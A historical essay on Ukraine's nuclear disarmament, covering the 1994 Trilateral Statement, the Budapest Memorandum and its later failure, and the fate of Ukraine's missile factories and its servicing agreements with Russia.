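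Isolation would have hurt Ukraine badly. Its nuclear power stations produced about 30 percent of the country's energy and ran on Russian fuel. It also needed the International Monetary Fund's help to end hyperinflation and stabilize its currency. Pifer believes that if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have lost its partnership with the United States, its special relationship with NATO and large-scale Western aid.

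The "inheritance" article also argues, against Mearsheimer, that Russia would have accepted nuclear weapons in Ukraine only under its own operational control, so some 30,000 missile troops would have stayed with the weapons and could have formed the core of an invasion. This objection holds against the kind of joint force that Gromov and Tolubko wanted, but it is weaker against an independent Ukrainian deterrent because many of those troops were already taking Ukraine's oath.

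### Unable in 1992, or unable ever?

There is strong evidence that Ukraine could not have used its strategic weapons in 1992. Pifer, Sinovets and Budjeryn disagree about a good deal, but none of them thinks Kyiv could have launched a missile that year. Arguments about Ukraine's disarmament often conflate this with the claim that Ukraine could never have used the weapons, however much time and money it spent, which goes well beyond the evidence.

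Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates from 1993 that Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain launch control. Blair judged that the initial cost of an improvised deterrent would be "relatively small". In 1993 the Russian military and the CIA received reports that Ukrainians were already interfering with the command system, but these are hard to corroborate, and Russia had a motive for raising the alarm.

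Sustaining such a force would have been much harder. Even with full control of the existing warheads, Ukraine would have had to maintain them without Russia's help and replace them when they wore out, which the foreign ministry expected within five to ten years. Only Russia had the plants to make replacements. Ukraine would also have needed satellites to supply targeting data and warn of an attack.

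Some accounts understate this gap. In the forum, the historian Robin Möser writes that Ukraine's inheritance allowed it "in principle" to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. *Ukraine* (2025), a review of Budjeryn's book by the Russian research institute PIR Center, also says the country had enrichment infrastructure. In her reply to Möser, Budjeryn flatly rejects this. Ukraine had the knowledge to build the missing stages of the fuel cycle but not the money, and it got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant.

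That study was part of a larger exercise in which Ukraine's space agency examined, in mid-1993, whether the country could develop its own control and guidance system for the SS-24s and build an enrichment plant and a warhead factory. The agency's former director, Andrew Zhalko-Tytarenko, told Budjeryn that it had found all of this possible, at a cost of about $3 billion. The foreign ministry separately estimated that reprocessing the material from expired warheads would cost $400 million to $500 million a year, though it is unclear whether that estimate included building a warhead factory.

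According to the "inheritance" article, Britain spent roughly 3 billion dollars in 2013 running a deterrent of 225 weapons, and France spent about 3.4 billion euros on its 280. Both countries put their weapons on submarines, which probably cost more to run than missiles in silos, but the comparison still suggests that the Ukrainian estimates were optimistic. In 2014, with a war in the east, Ukraine's whole defense budget was only about 6 billion dollars.

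Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons from a less favorable starting point, despite poverty and foreign disapproval. They conclude that what Ukraine lacked was the habit of thinking in terms of deterrence. The comparison is fair as far as technology goes. But Ukraine relied on Russia, the state it would have wanted to deter, to service its warheads and supply fuel for its power stations, and Russia could have withdrawn both while Ukraine was trying to take control of the missiles. None of the other three countries began with such a dependence on the state it wanted to deter.

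They are more convincing about what the government tried to do. Lopata told Sinovets that nobody ever asked the general staff to work out options for taking operational control, and Kravchuk and Kostenko both said that they had not seriously considered taking it. Their denials are not conclusive, because many of the relevant files remain classified and Sinovets herself suspects that Kravchuk was interested in a deterrent. But the lack of any instruction to the general staff does fit the government's decision to let the SS-19s go and bargain over the SS-24s. Pifer thinks that Ukraine might have decided quite differently if people in Kyiv had seriously believed that Russia would one day invade. In her interviews and archival research, Budjeryn found no widespread fear in the early 1990s of a major war with Russia.

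## The Trilateral Statement and the Budapest Memorandum

By 1993 the Ukrainian government was arguing less about whether to give up the strategic warheads than about what it would get for them. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) sets out Ukraine's demands as four questions: what would protect Ukraine once the weapons were gone; who would pay for the uranium in them; who would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers; and where and on what terms the destruction would take place. Ukraine and Russia spent most of the year trying to settle these questions by themselves. They came close to a deal on the uranium, but it collapsed in September over a single word, and the United States then took over much of the bargaining.

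### The word "all"

In January 1993 Yuri Dubinin, the veteran diplomat who led the Russian delegation, made an offer that hardly changed afterwards. Ukraine would send every strategic warhead to Russia, and Russia would send back fuel for Ukrainian power stations, equivalent to the nuclear material in the warheads minus the cost of processing it. Dubinin (2005) writes in *Diplomaticheskii Marafon* that he deliberately held nothing in reserve because he thought it improper to haggle over nuclear weapons. This was a strange way to open the talks, because the Ukrainians had come to bargain and he had nothing left to concede.

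The two delegations met at a sanatorium in Irpen, outside Kyiv. Dubinin read out Kravchuk's May 1992 letter to Bush, which promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and asked the deputy defense minister, Ivan Bizhan, whether the promise still held. Bizhan answered in generalities. Dubinin asked again whether Ukraine would eliminate all of the weapons, and remarked that "the shorter the question, the longer the answer". He gave the Ukrainians until morning to put their position in writing. They then asked for several more days but never delivered the statement. Talks between the nuclear engineers went better. The Ukrainian experts admitted that they lacked the data to compare forms of compensation and were afraid of miscalculating.

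In August the two prime ministers, Viktor Chernomyrdin and Leonid Kuchma, revived the talks, and officials drafted agreements on the warheads, the fuel and the servicing of missiles. Kravchuk and Yeltsin confirmed the drafts at Massandra on 3 September. They agreed that all the warheads would leave Ukraine within two years of the Rada's ratification of START. They also announced a deal on the Black Sea Fleet.

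Both deals collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving away too much, and Russia accused Ukraine of tampering with the warhead agreement. According to Pifer, Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, Anton Buteyko, reportedly struck out the word "all". Russian and Ukrainian officials still disagree about whether he did this before or after the two sides had initialed the text. If he did it afterward, it was close to bad faith rather than ordinary negotiation. The deletion was clearly meant to let Ukraine keep the 460 warheads on its SS-24s, which in Kyiv's view START did not cover.

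For a while Moscow behaved as if the agreement still stood. A Russian letter to Kyiv, published by the National Security Archive, refers to a timetable for withdrawing "all nuclear warheads" and to a fuel contract for 1994. Dubinin believed that he and the Ukrainians would have reached a settlement if the Americans had left them alone. The final agreement did keep the exchange of warheads for fuel almost unchanged. But the Ukrainians wanted the Americans involved in the talks because Russia had no money to dismantle Ukraine's missiles, it refused to pay for the tactical warheads it had already collected, and its promise to respect Ukraine's borders was the one they trusted least.

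### The Rada sets its conditions

On 18 November 1993 the Rada ratified START and the Lisbon Protocol with so many conditions that neither Washington nor Moscow accepted the ratification. The deputies in effect renounced Ukraine's promise in the protocol to join the NPT in the shortest possible time. They asserted ownership of the weapons and agreed to give up less than half of the launchers and warheads, and only if Ukraine received security guarantees and foreign money. They also wanted payment for the uranium in the tactical warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992.

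Clinton telephoned Kravchuk to protest. Kravchuk said publicly that Ukraine had to get rid of the weapons and that he would take the matter to a new parliament. The November resolution still helped him, because the other two governments could see from it what Ukraine would want in return for its consent. After the agreement of January 1994, he wrote to the Rada's speaker, Ivan Pliushch, and presented the three-way negotiations as his way of carrying out the resolution. The University of Maryland Digital Archive holds the letter.

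Pifer wondered whether the president's office and the Rada had planned this together, with the deputies playing the "bad cop". In the forum by Pifer and colleagues, he recalls that he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019, and the official avoided answering. Coordination would have made sense, but the deputies' genuine distrust of the executive explains the vote just as well.

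### How three governments reached a text

Yeltsin suggested three-way talks to Clinton in Tokyo in July 1993, and American, Russian and Ukrainian diplomats first met in London in August. The United States had refused to release dismantlement aid until the Rada ratified START and approved joining the NPT. This had brought no progress, and from June the United States was willing to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, which the government could do without a vote.

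In December Chernomyrdin complained to Vice President Al Gore that Kyiv was telling Moscow and Washington different things. Strobe Talbott, who ran American policy toward the former Soviet states, proposed that he and the Russian deputy foreign minister, Georgiy Mamedov, go to Kyiv together so that both governments would hear the same answers. The American deputy defense secretary went with them, and Mamedov was the only Russian delegate. The Ukrainian delegation, led by Deputy Prime Minister Valeriy Shmarov, turned out to be practical, and on 3 and 4 January 1994 the three delegations settled nearly everything in Washington.

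The agreement almost fell through the following week. Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January on his way to Moscow and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. He warned Kravchuk that backing out would put his welcome in Moscow at risk and badly damage relations with the United States. The next evening Clinton also had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the text. The three presidents signed it in the Kremlin on 14 January.

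### The four answers

The signed Trilateral Statement and its annex answer each of Ukraine's questions in four typed pages (National Security Archive, *January 14 Trilateral Statement*, 1994).

Russia and the United States promised to give Ukraine security assurances, and reported that Britain would give the same ones. The three countries would give them only after START had come into force and Ukraine had joined the NPT, so Ukraine had to begin shipping warheads before it received any.

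Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads with fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods used in reactors. Fuel and warheads would be delivered at the same time, which limited how much each government had to trust the other. The presidents also recognized that Belarus and Kazakhstan should receive compensation, though the annex gives quantities only for Ukraine.

The United States promised at least $175 million toward dismantling, out of nearly $800 million for all four states. By March the offer had doubled, with $177 million already committed and another $175 million planned for fiscal years 1994 and 1995, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (govinfo, 1994).

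The warheads would go to Russia, where Ukrainian representatives would watch the dismantling. Russian officers considered the Ukrainian presence almost unprecedented and did not want Americans there too. Russia would service the warheads until they left Ukraine. Ukraine would remove the warheads from all its SS-24s within ten months, which ended the argument over whether START covered the missiles.

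### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The annex required a first exchange within ten months: Russia would send Ukraine fuel assemblies containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads from SS-19 and SS-24 missiles. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to make the fuel in advance, so the United States paid it $60 million up front and deducted the sum from its later payments for Russian uranium.

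That later money came from the "Megatons to Megawatts" program. In February 1993 Russia had agreed to dilute 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. American officials told the Russians soon afterwards that the sale could go ahead only if Ukraine received a fair return for the uranium from its weapons. The sale eventually earned Russia about $17 billion, so this condition gave the Americans considerable influence over a dispute in which they had no claim.

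The arithmetic of dilution is simple. Weapons uranium contains about 90 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and reactor fuel about 4.5 percent. Suppose a plant dilutes one ton of weapons uranium with material that contains 1.5 percent, and call the tons of fuel that come out *x*. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

0.90 + 0.015(*x* − 1) = 0.045*x*

This gives *x* = 29.5, which is close to the program's official totals. By the end of 2013 Russia had turned the 500 tons of weapons uranium into 14,446 tons of fuel, a ratio of 28.9 to 1. Officials counted the 500 tons as the contents of about 20,000 warheads, an accounting average of 25 kilograms each, though actual warheads vary.

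On the same average, the first 200 Ukrainian warheads contained 5 tons of weapons uranium, enough for roughly 145 tons of fuel, but Ukraine was to receive 100 tons of fuel. Russia's right to deduct its costs could account for the gap, or the negotiators may have picked two round numbers so that shipments could begin. All 1,900 strategic warheads would have held about 47 tons of weapons uranium, worth some $1.6 billion at the price Russia eventually obtained, before deducting Russia's costs. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* put Ukraine's prospective share at $1 billion on the day of the signing, which is plausible after those deductions.

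### What the presidents put in letters

Neither the statement nor the annex mentions tactical weapons. Russia was willing to pay for the uranium in them by writing off part of Ukraine's gas debt. Talbott had suggested this, pointing out that Ukraine could not pay the $1.5 billion to $2 billion it owed anyway. But Mamedov would not let Russia acknowledge the write-off publicly, because tactical weapons had been deployed in most of the Soviet republics and the others might ask for the same compensation. Ukraine was prepared to give up its last warhead by 1 June 1996, but Shmarov wanted to keep the date secret so that the Rada would not learn how soon it was.

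The Americans solved both problems with private letters between the presidents rather than a secret annex. Kravchuk's letter gave the date, Yeltsin's promised compensation for the tactical warheads, and Clinton's acknowledged both. In the National Security Archive's published record of the Moscow meeting, one of the presidents describes the letters as part of the package and gives the withdrawal period as 28½ months. That fits the June date, so the 24½ months in Pifer's account must be a mistake.

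In February Russian and Ukrainian officials set the debt relief at $400 million to $520 million, or about $150,000 to $200,000 for each of some 2,600 tactical warheads. At the American program's price, the uranium in an average warhead was worth about $850,000. Tactical warheads may have contained less uranium, and Ukraine was also in a weaker bargaining position because Russia already had them.

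The exchange went surprisingly well. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March 1994, and the fuel began to arrive in April, after Ukraine complained that Russia was slow to send it. In May 1996 a quarrel over the debt relief threatened to hold up the last shipments. The two governments settled it, and the final two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

### Ukraine joins the NPT as an "owner"

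On 3 February 1994 the Rada ratified START and the Lisbon Protocol again, by 260 votes to 3, this time without the objectionable conditions. It would not yet approve joining the NPT. Kuchma, who defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election that summer, urged the deputies in person to approve accession, and they did so on 16 November by 301 votes to 8.

The law the deputies passed still described Ukraine as the owner of the nuclear weapons it had inherited, and it was to take effect only after the nuclear powers signed a document giving Ukraine security guarantees. The deputies added that Ukraine would treat the use or threat of force against it by a nuclear state as an exceptional circumstance that jeopardized its supreme interests. They took this language from the NPT's withdrawal clause, which allows a member to leave on three months' notice. Ukraine thus reserved a reason to leave the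 treaty, but it has never used it.

American and British lawyers were willing to read the law as accession by a non-nuclear state. Their governments were depositaries, which receive the treaty's documents, and had some freedom to interpret an ambiguous one. The Russian foreign ministry refused, complaining that the law left Ukraine's status unclear. Nobody expected the Rada to vote a third time, so the Americans proposed that Kuchma hand over the law with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Negotiators finished the note in the early hours of 5 December in Budapest, where the leaders had gathered for a European security summit, and the ceremony took place later that morning.

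### The memorandum, paragraph by paragraph

The document that Kuchma, Yeltsin, Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major, signed there fills about a page and a half. The text is in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). Russia, Britain and the United States make the first five pledges, and all four signatories make the sixth:

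1. They reaffirm their commitment to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They reaffirm their obligation to refrain from the threat or use of force against Ukraine, and will never use their weapons against it except in self-defense or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter.
3. They reaffirm their commitment to refrain from economic coercion intended to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests.
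4. They reaffirm their commitment to seek immediate Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it becomes the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. They reaffirm their commitment not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, unless such a state attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear power.
6. They and Ukraine will consult if a situation raises a question about these commitments.

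The Budapest Memorandum's repeated use of "reaffirm" dates back to 1992, when Baker feared that a new pledge to Ukraine would lead every other former Soviet republic to ask for one. His adviser James Timbie pointed out that Ukraine, as a non-nuclear member of the NPT, would automatically be covered by the standard American promise not to use nuclear weapons against such states. He added that the United States had already accepted the rules on borders, force and coercion in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Baker agreed to collect these in one document as long as it contained nothing new. Paragraphs 1 to 5 of the memorandum accordingly restate existing commitments.

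Only paragraph 6 of the Budapest Memorandum was new, and Kyiv valued it highly. It gave Ukraine a right to call the other signatories to a meeting, but it sets no deadline for the meeting and no consequence for failing to attend. The memorandum omits the presidents' recognition in the Trilateral Statement that borders could change "only by peaceful and consensual means", although the Helsinki principles, to which paragraph 1 refers, contain much the same rule.

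Paragraph 4 of the Budapest Memorandum is weaker than it first appears. It seems to apply only to aggression or threats involving nuclear weapons, so a conventional invasion would not trigger it. It also commits the three powers only to seek action from the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto.

Belarus and Kazakhstan signed nearly identical memoranda at the same ceremony, which The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* describes. France and China separately gave Ukraine similar assurances. The five START parties also exchanged ratification documents, and the treaty came into force more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev signed it.

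### "Assurance" and "guarantee"

In American usage, a security guarantee obliges the giver to defend the other state, as NATO members must defend one another, while an assurance is a promise to respect that state. Ukraine wanted a guarantee, and in July 1993 its deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed a treaty on the subject in Washington. The Americans objected strongly. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to ask the Senate to approve such a commitment, and State Department lawyers checked the wording of the assurances to keep them political rather than legally binding.

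Russian and Ukrainian use one word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", so the Budapest Memorandum's title has "assurances" in English and "guarantees" in the other two languages. When the three delegations compared the language versions of the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, the US side read into the negotiating record that "guarantee" was to mean "assurance" wherever it appeared, and the Russians and Ukrainians confirmed this. Ukraine's diplomats therefore knew they were getting assurances, but ordinary Ukrainians, who read about *harantii*, had much less chance to know. Even the record of the presidents' meeting uses the phrase "full guarantees of security", according to the National Security Archive.

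### The pledges fail

Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum for nearly twenty years. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* finds this curious, because Ukraine had earlier occasions to do so. Russia and Ukraine came into conflict over the island of Tuzla in 2003, and in 2013 Russia restricted trade to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. Those restrictions looked very much like the coercion that paragraph 3 forbids.

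In late February 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. Russian forces then instigated fighting in the Donbas in eastern Ukraine. Kyiv asked for consultations under paragraph 6. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not join them although he was in the city. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. At Munich on 19 February 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times to convene the signatories and would now try a fourth time. If that failed too, he said, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole package of 1994 decisions. Russia invaded five days later. Putin had already cited the danger of a Ukrainian nuclear bomb as one of his reasons.

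Russian officials have given several explanations of why none of this broke the memorandum. In March 2014, Putin argued that the overthrow of President Viktor Yanukovych had been a revolution, and that Russia had signed nothing with the new state emerging from it. But a state keeps its rights and obligations when its government changes, even if the change is irregular. Putin's argument also conflicted with Russia's own claim to the Soviet Union's treaties and UN seat, which rested on the idea that a state could survive the loss of fourteen republics.

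That spring the Russian foreign ministry argued that Russia had never promised to keep any part of Ukraine in the country against the will of the people there. This is true, but Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to violate them by force, and its troops controlled Crimea before anyone there voted. Lavrov later claimed that the memorandum's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but paragraphs 1 to 3 contain others.

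In 2022 Putin justified the invasion of Ukraine as self-defense, which paragraph 2 of the Budapest Memorandum permits. But Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and on 2 March the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to condemn the invasion as aggression.

Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal for promises of* (2025) faults Britain and the United States for doing too little to stop Russia. That may well be right as a political criticism, but the memorandum's text required them to respect Ukraine's borders and to meet when Ukraine asked, and they did both.

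### Is the memorandum binding?

Ukraine has always treated the memorandum as a treaty. It printed the text in an official collection of its treaties and registered the document with the United Nations on 2 October 2014, after losing Crimea. The United States considers it a political commitment. In April 2013, less than a year before Ukraine lost Crimea, the American embassy in Minsk set an awkward precedent for Ukraine by taking that position on Belarus's own memorandum. Belarus had complained that US sanctions broke the memorandum's promise against economic coercion, and the embassy replied that the document was not legally binding and that the sanctions did not violate it in any case.

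Registration does not settle whether the memorandum is a treaty, because the UN secretariat does not rule on that question. The text offers support to both sides. The English version uses "obligation" only in paragraph 2, on the use of force, where the UN Charter already imposes a legal duty, and uses the weaker word "commitment" everywhere else. But the Russian and Ukrainian versions use the ordinary word for an obligation in all five paragraphs, and the three versions are equally valid. The understanding that the Americans read out in January 1994 concerned the word "guarantee", not this difference.

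Whether the memorandum was a treaty hardly matters for judging Russia. Pifer points out in the 2025 forum that Russia's attacks also violated the UN Charter and its 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine, and nobody doubts that those are binding. A ruling that the memorandum was a treaty would bind Ukraine's other partners only to its terms, which include no promise to defend Ukraine.

### Was it a reasonable exchange in 1994?

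Whether Ukraine decided sensibly in 1994 depends on what its government knew then and what alternatives it had. The subtitle of the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) fairly summarizes the exchange as deteriorating warheads for fuel rods, debt relief and international standing. Ukraine gave up weapons that it could not fire and would have struggled to maintain. In return, it received their approximate value in fuel, several hundred million dollars to dismantle the missiles, and access to Western governments and lenders during an economic collapse.

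The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* disputes this. It draws on newly found records from American, British, German and UN archives to argue that Ukraine did not lack the technical ability to operate the weapons and that they could have made it safer. If the records bear this out, Ukraine had more bargaining power than its negotiators admitted, but not necessarily enough to secure a guarantee. Some officials in the Bush administration had seen a nuclear Ukraine as a useful hedge against Russia, but none of them chose to challenge Baker. By 1994 Washington had not yet extended its protection even to Poland, and Yeltsin publicly attacked NATO enlargement on the day of the Budapest signing. Nothing Kyiv could have offered would have secured a guarantee, and its missiles were aging.

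The exchange therefore seems reasonable given what Ukraine's leaders knew. Ukraine traded warheads for fuel shipment by shipment, so it could withhold warheads if the fuel stopped coming. The weakness was that it could not do the same if the security pledges proved worthless, because by then the weapons would be gone.

The pledges were supposed to restrain Russia, but Russia ignored them once it had decided to use force. The peace before 2014 is little evidence that they worked, since there is no sign that Russia wanted to invade earlier and held back because of the memorandum. The document may have given Ukraine a moral claim on American and British help, but both countries also had strong reasons of their own to help.

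### What Ukraine asks for now

Ukrainian leaders have compared later offers with the Budapest Memorandum. In talks with Russia in Istanbul in the spring of 2022, Ukraine sought a treaty under which a group of guarantor states would come to its defense. Russia wanted to be a guarantor and to require that all the guarantors agree before acting. This would have repeated the defect of paragraph 4 by giving the most likely attacker a veto over the response.

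In 2024 Ukraine signed bilateral security agreements with Britain, the United States and many other countries. The American agreement, signed in June, calls for consultations within 24 hours of a new Russian attack, whereas paragraph 6 of the memorandum sets no deadline. But the United States promised weapons and other support rather than troops, and the Senate never voted on the agreement. In October Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance, then clarified that it was not building a bomb. In December, just before the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, the foreign ministry said that Ukraine would accept no substitute for joining NATO. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) says the 1994 decision still haunts Kyiv.

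On 14 December 2025, before meeting American envoys in Berlin, Zelensky gave up the demand for NATO membership. He said Ukraine could instead accept an American guarantee modeled on Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause, together with guarantees from European states, Canada and Japan. He insisted that the guarantees be legally binding. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine on sending troops there after a ceasefire. Zelensky said the same month that the text of the American guarantee was ready. He said it would go to the US Congress and the Rada for ratification once signed, whereas American officials had designed the Budapest Memorandum so that Congress would never have to vote on it.

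## Ukraine's missile factories and bombers

After the last warheads left in 1996, Ukraine still had dozens of long-range bombers and the factories that had built the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles. Nobody seriously disputed that the factories belonged to Ukraine. They stood on its soil, a Ukrainian law of September 1991 had claimed them, and Russia did not ask for them back. The bombers could have been flown out, but their units had joined Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine had little use for nuclear bombers or missiles with ten warheads, but Russia could use both, so their value depended largely on what Russia would pay.

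### What the factories could and could not make

In Dnipro, known as Dnipropetrovsk until 2016, the Pivdenne design bureau (Yuzhnoye in Russian) designed missiles and the Pivdenmash factory (Yuzhmash) built them. Their best-known product was the SS-18, a liquid-fueled missile that weighs over 210 tonnes at launch. It can carry ten warheads up to 11,000 kilometers, according to Interfax's *Russian center to service Ukraine-made strategic missiles*. They also produced the solid-fueled SS-24 and many of the rockets that launched Soviet satellites. A plant in nearby Pavlohrad made solid-fuel engines, and the Khartron works in Kharkiv made guidance and control systems. Budjeryn considers these plants and their staff the Soviet nuclear industry's most painful loss from the breakup.

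Ukraine could therefore design, build and guide an intercontinental missile, but it had nowhere to test one and could not make a warhead. In February 1993 the foreign ministry estimated that the country had about a third of the components of an independent nuclear missile program.

The missiles in Ukraine also needed parts from abroad. Volodymyr Selivanov, the president's national security adviser, reported in November 1992 that 75 to 85 percent of their components and spare parts came from Russia and Belarus. Most of the missiles were Russian-built SS-19s, so the figure probably exaggerates how much Pivdenmash's own products relied on foreign suppliers. Still, the factory had been part of a supply chain that spanned the Soviet Union, and most of the other suppliers were now outside Ukraine.

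### Konyukhov's proposed exchange

Russia also depended on Ukraine, because it relied on engineers in Dnipro to service its SS-18 missiles. In April 1992, Pivdenne's chief designer, Stanislav Konyukhov, therefore proposed an exchange in which Ukraine would work on Russia's SS-18s and Russia would work on the warheads in Ukraine. If one government then refused to do its part, the other could refuse too.

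A Russian refusal would have done more harm than a Ukrainian one, though. If Dnipro had stopped work, Russia would have trusted some of its aging missiles less, but it had other missiles and a submarine fleet. If Russia had stopped, Ukraine would have been left with hundreds of deteriorating warheads a few years after Chernobyl. General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, was among the officials who warned in November 1992 that the weapons were in poor condition and many warheads were nearing the end of their service life. Selivanov thought another Chernobyl was in the making.

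At the talks in Irpen two months later, the environment minister, Yuriy Kostenko, accused Russia of deliberately withholding parts and maintenance to create a nuclear hazard in Ukraine and use it to apply pressure. Russia had an obvious interest in making the warheads look too dangerous to keep, but the safety problem was real, and Russia had it too. In July 1993 the directors of defense factories in both countries wrote to both presidents about it.

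Something close to Konyukhov's exchange did come about. Under the settlement of January 1994, Russia serviced the warheads until they left Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers continued to service Russia's missiles. By the middle of 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left, while Russia still needed help with its SS-18s. Ukraine could not use this need as leverage, because it was short of money and the factory had too little work to turn away a paying customer.

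### Thirty years of servicing agreements

Russia and Ukraine signed an agreement on "warranty and designer maintenance" of strategic missiles in Yalta on 3 September 1993. It continued the Soviet practice of making a missile's builder responsible for its upkeep. Kravchuk and Yeltsin met at nearby Massandra the same day and made a deal on the warheads, which collapsed almost at once. The maintenance agreement formally remained in force until March 2023, when Volodymyr Zelensky terminated it by decree, according to Interfax's *Ukraine withdraws from agreement with Russia on maintenance of strategic missile systems*.

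A broader text, the National Security Archive's *Agreement Between the Russian Federation and Ukraine about Cooperation*, covers the development, production and operation of missiles and spacecraft. It commits both countries to keeping their existing economic ties and system of payments, on the grounds that breaking those ties would cause "unjustified material expenses". Factory directors in both countries had good reason to agree.

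Russia's need for Dnipro grew as the missiles aged. The last version of the SS-18 entered service between 1988 and 1992 with a 15-year warranty, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine Terminates Agreement With Russia To Extend Life Of Satan Missile System* ("Satan" is the NATO name for the SS-18). The warranties ran out between 2003 and 2007. On 21 February 2006, weeks after Russia had briefly cut off Ukraine's gas, the two governments agreed to extend the missiles' working life. Both sides evidently wanted to keep missile servicing separate from their other disputes.

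### Ukraine stops servicing Russia's missiles

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 ended this cooperation, but not immediately. In early April Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, Vitaliy Yarema, said that making products for Russia "that will later be aimed against us would be complete insanity", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns Ukraine Against Missile Technology Sale* (2014). President Petro Poroshenko ordered a halt to military cooperation in June. But on 19 June TASS, the Russian state news agency, cited a Pivdenne representative as saying that the bureau was still maintaining the SS-18s. Its specialists kept visiting Russia, mainly for space projects, and the bureau considered itself free to continue until the president issued a formal decree.

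By late August the work had stopped. Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, the head of Ukraine's security service, announced that the contracts had ended, and Viktor Esin, a retired missile general, confirmed this to Interfax. Esin said that Russia had given the work to the Makeyev center, a Russian bureau that designs missiles for submarines. He was certain the center would manage the work until the SS-18s were retired in 2020 or 2021, because it had long experience with liquid-fueled missiles.

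That experience was with missiles of Makeyev's own design, so Esin may have been less confident than he sounded. In 2012 the Russian missile forces had put the SS-18's service life at 30 years and hoped to extend it to 33. By June 2014, while Pivdenne was still servicing the missiles, the forces had lowered the figure to 27, possibly because the conflict over Crimea had made it harder to rely on engineers from Dnipro.

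Russia had already decided to replace the SS-18 before the Crimean crisis. In December 2013, the commander of its missile forces announced that a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, would enter service in 2018. Interfax was already describing Makeyev as the Sarmat's designer in August 2014, although some later accounts suggest that the missile was a result of the break. Kyiv Post, for example, writes that work on it passed to Makeyev after 2014. The break probably made the replacement more urgent and more difficult, since Russia now had to keep the old missile working and finish the new one without the people who had designed the SS-18.

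The Sarmat missed the 2018 date. In Ukrainian News Agency's *Russia Cannot Bring Sarmat Missile To A Close*, an analyst named Wright links its difficulties to the loss of Ukrainian engineers, noting that after 1991 Russia had to rely on other countries to support its existing programs. His explanation is plausible, but heavy missiles run late for many reasons, and a Ukrainian outlet had a motive to favor it.

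Ukraine stopped the work long before it cancelled the agreements. Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates agreement with Russia on supply of weapons and military equipment* reports that the cabinet ended, without debate, a 1995 agreement on the mutual supply of weapons, spare parts and repairs. The cabinet terminated the 2006 agreement on extending the SS-18's life only on 6 January 2023, almost a year after Russia's full-scale invasion began, according to Interfax's *Ukraine terminates agreement with Russia on missile system operation*. It cited a "radical change in the circumstances", which prevented the designer and the manufacturer from servicing missiles in Russia. The last agreement it ended was the one signed in Yalta in 1993.

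### Civilian rockets and the loss of the Russian market

The Soviet government had kept Pivdenmash busy with large orders, which dried up after independence. Yus, a veteran Pivdenne designer, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the following years were "trying".

In February 1993, Ukraine's foreign ministry considered keeping some intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads and continuing to build missiles for Ukraine itself. According to Budjeryn's dissertation, the ministry thought this would preserve production at the Pivdenmash factory and secure Ukraine's place as a missile exporter. But other countries would still have shunned Ukraine, the nuclear powers would have aimed weapons at it, and it would have received no security guarantees. Ukraine eventually gave up its strategic missiles and turned to space rockets.

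By 2015 Pivdenmash was building the first stage of the Antares rocket for the American company Orbital Sciences, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). It was also developing the Cyclone-4 with Brazil's space agency and taking part in the European Vega program. The Carnegie Endowment puts the Antares contract at $1.9 billion through 2018, but that is also the value of Orbital's own contract with NASA to supply the International Space Station, so Pivdenmash's share was presumably far smaller.

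Two of the factory's most important space projects still depended on Russia. The Zenit rocket had a Russian main engine. It flew from the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan and, from 1999, from a floating platform for Sea Launch, a joint venture of Russian, Ukrainian, American and Norwegian companies. The other project, the Dnepr, was a retired SS-18 missile that Pivdenmash converted into a space launcher under a 1997 agreement. Kosmotras, a Moscow company, sold the flights to commercial and scientific customers. Both countries earned money from missiles that Russia would otherwise have had to scrap.

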